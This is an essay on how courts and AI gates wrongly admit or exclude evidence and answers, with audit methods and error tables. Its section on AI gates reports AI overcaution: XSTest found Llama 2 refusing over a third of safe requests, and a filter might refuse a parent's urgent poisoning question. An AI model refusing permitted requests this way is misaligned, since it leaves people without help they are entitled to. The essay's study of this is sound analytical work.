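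Experience is an especially poor guide when nobody tells the examiner about mistakes. In *Up to the Courts Managing Forensic Testimony with Limited Scientific Validity*, a judge recalls asking a witness for his method's error rate. The witness said it was zero, because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. His testimony may have contributed to those convictions, so they could not confirm that it was correct.

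### Why the reports changed so little

Judges kept admitting most of these methods, partly because earlier judges had. A court that admitted bite-mark evidence in the 1970s had no adequate studies, but later courts could cite its decision instead of examining the method again. The *Reference Guide* warns that many rulings on forensic comparison predate the two reports and may conflict with them.

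Defendants also have fewer resources to challenge a method. A prosecutor can call an analyst from a government laboratory, while a defendant who cannot afford an expert usually has to ask the court for money. In the federal trial opinions Risinger studied, prosecutors challenged defence experts 42 times and defendants challenged prosecution experts 12 times. Unequal resources could explain some of that difference, though defence lawyers may also have skipped challenges they expected to lose.

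Appeals courts seldom correct a trial judge's errors about expert testimony, because they defer to the judge on whether to admit it. Even when they find an error, they may uphold the conviction if the other evidence was strong. A ruling that the judge did not abuse their discretion doesn't establish that the expert's method works, but the next trial judge can cite it as if it did.

Courts have become somewhat stricter. The official note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702 says that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and that judges should ask for an estimated error rate where possible. Some judges now admit only part of an expert's opinion, such as letting a firearms examiner tell the jury that a gun cannot be ruled out, but not that it fired the bullet. Maryland's highest court ruled in *Abruquah v. State* (2023) that an examiner should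 not have given an unqualified opinion that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

The *Reference Guide*, written for federal judges and released at the end of 2025, reports that bite-mark analysis appears to be gradually disappearing but that some parties still offer it. It predicts that the method will keep coming up for years as prisoners contest old convictions. Excluding bite-mark evidence today doesn't help someone convicted on it in 1990 unless a court reopens the case.

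### A disputed exclusion: the Bendectin evidence

A filter can also exclude sound evidence, and if that happened in the litigation over the nausea drug Bendectin, the families who sued bore the error. Their experts relied on animal experiments, on the drug's chemical similarity to substances known to harm a fetus, and on an unpublished reanalysis of human data. The trial judge excluded their testimony because published studies of some 130,000 women had not found that the drug caused birth defects.

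Critics of this approach object that scientists do not discard animal evidence. The philosopher Carl Cranor told Science News that the International Agency for Research on Cancer relied on animal studies for nearly half of the substances it called probable human carcinogens. He also examined 64 federal lawsuits over toxic substances that involved medical case reports, and found that judges rejected testimony based on those reports in 36. Health agencies accept such reports as one kind of evidence about cause.

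Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, disagreed. He thought rulings had come closer to scientific practice since *Daubert*, although many judges were struggling with the task. In addition, a regulator may restrict a chemical on suspicion, before anyone is hurt, while a civil court must decide whether the chemical probably caused a particular injury.

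For Bendectin, the judge was probably right. Animal studies are most useful when nobody has studied people, and researchers had already studied many people. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a new pill with the same two active ingredients for nausea in pregnancy. The lawsuits also did harm. The manufacturer stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 while facing these suits, even though the drug never lost its official approval. As a result, pregnant women who had not sued anyone lost a treatment.

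The same reasoning would be unfair if judges applied it to a chemical that nobody has studied in people. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, points out that a company may have kept its workers' exposure records from outside researchers. If a court then insists on human studies, the injured workers suffer for a gap in the evidence that the company helped create.

### When AI gates withhold good answers

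A harm filter and an accuracy gate can both withhold a good answer. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine is dangerous for a toddler who has just swallowed some. The harm filter might refuse because the question mentions poisoning, and the accuracy gate might withhold the answer because it finds no source for the dose. The parent gets no answer either way, but the developer would fix the filter by improving how it interprets requests and the gate by giving it better medical sources.

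Developers can miss a harm filter's false blocks if they test it only on dangerous requests, because a model that refuses everything will get a perfect score. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) instead uses 250 safe requests that sound unsafe, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, run with its default instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. That model is long out of date and its refusal rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the same kind of test still works.

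Some gates block a whole subject to avoid errors within it. In 2024, Google restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer and directed users to its search engine. A rule like this can stop the chatbot from giving a false polling date, but it also withholds correct ones. This loss matters less for users who can easily follow the referral and search for themselves.

False blocks can also fall more heavily on some groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in African American English as offensive. A filter built on these models would have blocked more of the harmless messages from people who wrote in that dialect.

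An accuracy gate can treat groups unequally even without any difference in language. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 checker for eye measurements blocked 13% of the accurate readings for patients with glaucoma and, judging by the figures given earlier, roughly 23% for patients without it. The checker's overall accuracy would not reveal that healthy patients lost a larger share of their accurate readings.

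### Filters that drop unfavourable findings

A gate can also mislead a reader when it passes no false claims and so has a false-pass rate of zero. Suppose a model has 100 true findings about a drug, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. The gate passes 90% of the favourable findings but only half of the unfavourable ones, perhaps because reports of side effects more often come from small studies that fail its quality test. The reader then sees 54 favourable findings and 20 unfavourable ones, so 73% of the findings appear favourable instead of 60%.

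*SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) describes how a sensible-looking rule can cause this. It covers AI agents that save procedures, called skills, and reuse them later. Before an agent reuses a skill, a gate checks whether old test results still support doing so. A result counts as support only if the conditions it depended on still hold. For example, tests of a refund skill on amounts up to $100 do not show that the skill may issue a $150 refund, particularly if a new policy requires a supervisor's approval.

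That rule is reasonable for successful tests but dangerous for failed ones. For example, a skill that backs up a database might have passed two recent tests of whether the backup files exist, but failed a test last year, with older software, of whether anyone could restore the data. A gate that admits only results from the current software will drop the failure and leave the two successes. The old failure may still reveal a fault in the skill, so Cho and Gupta would evaluate it separately as a possible "defeater", a reason to withdraw support from a claim. Otherwise, they warn, a policy could hide adverse evidence by filtering it out.

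This could produce many false blocks, because almost any skill has failed at some point. To limit them, Cho and Gupta add a third outcome besides allowing and denying. The gate denies reuse when it finds a clear prohibition, allows it when the skill meets every requirement and no serious doubt remains, and otherwise requests a new test or a review. The old restore failure would then lead to one new restore test instead of a permanent ban. The proposal is untested, and Cho and Gupta acknowledge that it depends on someone listing every condition that matters. If nobody records that restoring data depends on the database software, the gate may keep relying on results that no longer apply.

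A gate on a model's research findings could likewise require strong evidence before the model can call a drug safe, but pass along a credible report of harm with a note about its weaknesses. The standard for safety is higher because a reader may stop looking for harm once she is told the drug is safe, whereas a report of harm gives her a reason to investigate.

### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs a record of every ruling. Risinger searched published opinions, so he missed an important oral ruling from the Oklahoma City bombing trial, in which the judge limited handwriting testimony. An AI system can easily log every claim it checks. The log should include the claim, the evidence given to the gate, the rule that decided the outcome, and the gate's version and purpose.

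The auditor then has to examine some of the blocked claims. Suppose a gate checks 10,000 claims, passes 9,000 and blocks 1,000. The auditor draws 200 at random from each group and has experts check them without telling them what the gate decided. They find that 10 of the 200 passed claims are wrong and 40 of the 200 blocked claims are correct. Scaling these results up to all 10,000 claims gives the following estimates.

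| | Passed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 8,550 | 200 | 8,750 |
| Wrong claims | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| All claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The gate blocked 200 of 8,750 correct claims, or 2.3%, and passed 450 of 1,250 wrong ones, or 36%. An auditor who looked only at the passed claims could not have calculated either rate, because both depend on how many of the blocked claims were correct. The estimates are also rough, since finding 40 correct claims in a sample of 200 blocked ones leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points on the share that were correct.

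The people or models who check the sample should be independent of the gate. Cho and Gupta note that if one model writes a skill, its specification and its tests, several favourable results may all repeat one misunderstanding. They give a formula for the number of independent judgments that *n* related ones are worth, when every pair has correlation *ρ*:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The real correlation between AI checkers is usually unknown, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the danger of treating them as independent than for measuring it.

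A low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,750 correct claims came from Spanish-language records, and the gate wrongly blocked 100 of them. That would be 10%, compared with 1.3% of the other correct claims. A random sample may contain too few claims from a small group to reveal this, so the auditor should sample each group separately.

The auditor should also compare the gate's errors on claims that helped the person or product they were about with its errors on claims that hurt them. For the drug findings, the auditor would report that the gate blocked 10% of true favourable findings and 50% of true unfavourable ones. Cho and Gupta recommend counting wrongful denials and reporting results for every case that reached the gate, not only those it allowed.

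Even after a complete audit, the developer must choose which errors to equalise. A gate can have the same error rates for two groups of people, yet a larger share of the claims it lets through can be wrong for one group, because that share also depends on how often the model is right about each group. A stricter gate for the group that the model gets wrong more often would let through fewer wrong claims about its members but would probably withhold more correct ones. The developer should ask the people in that group which mistake harms them more.
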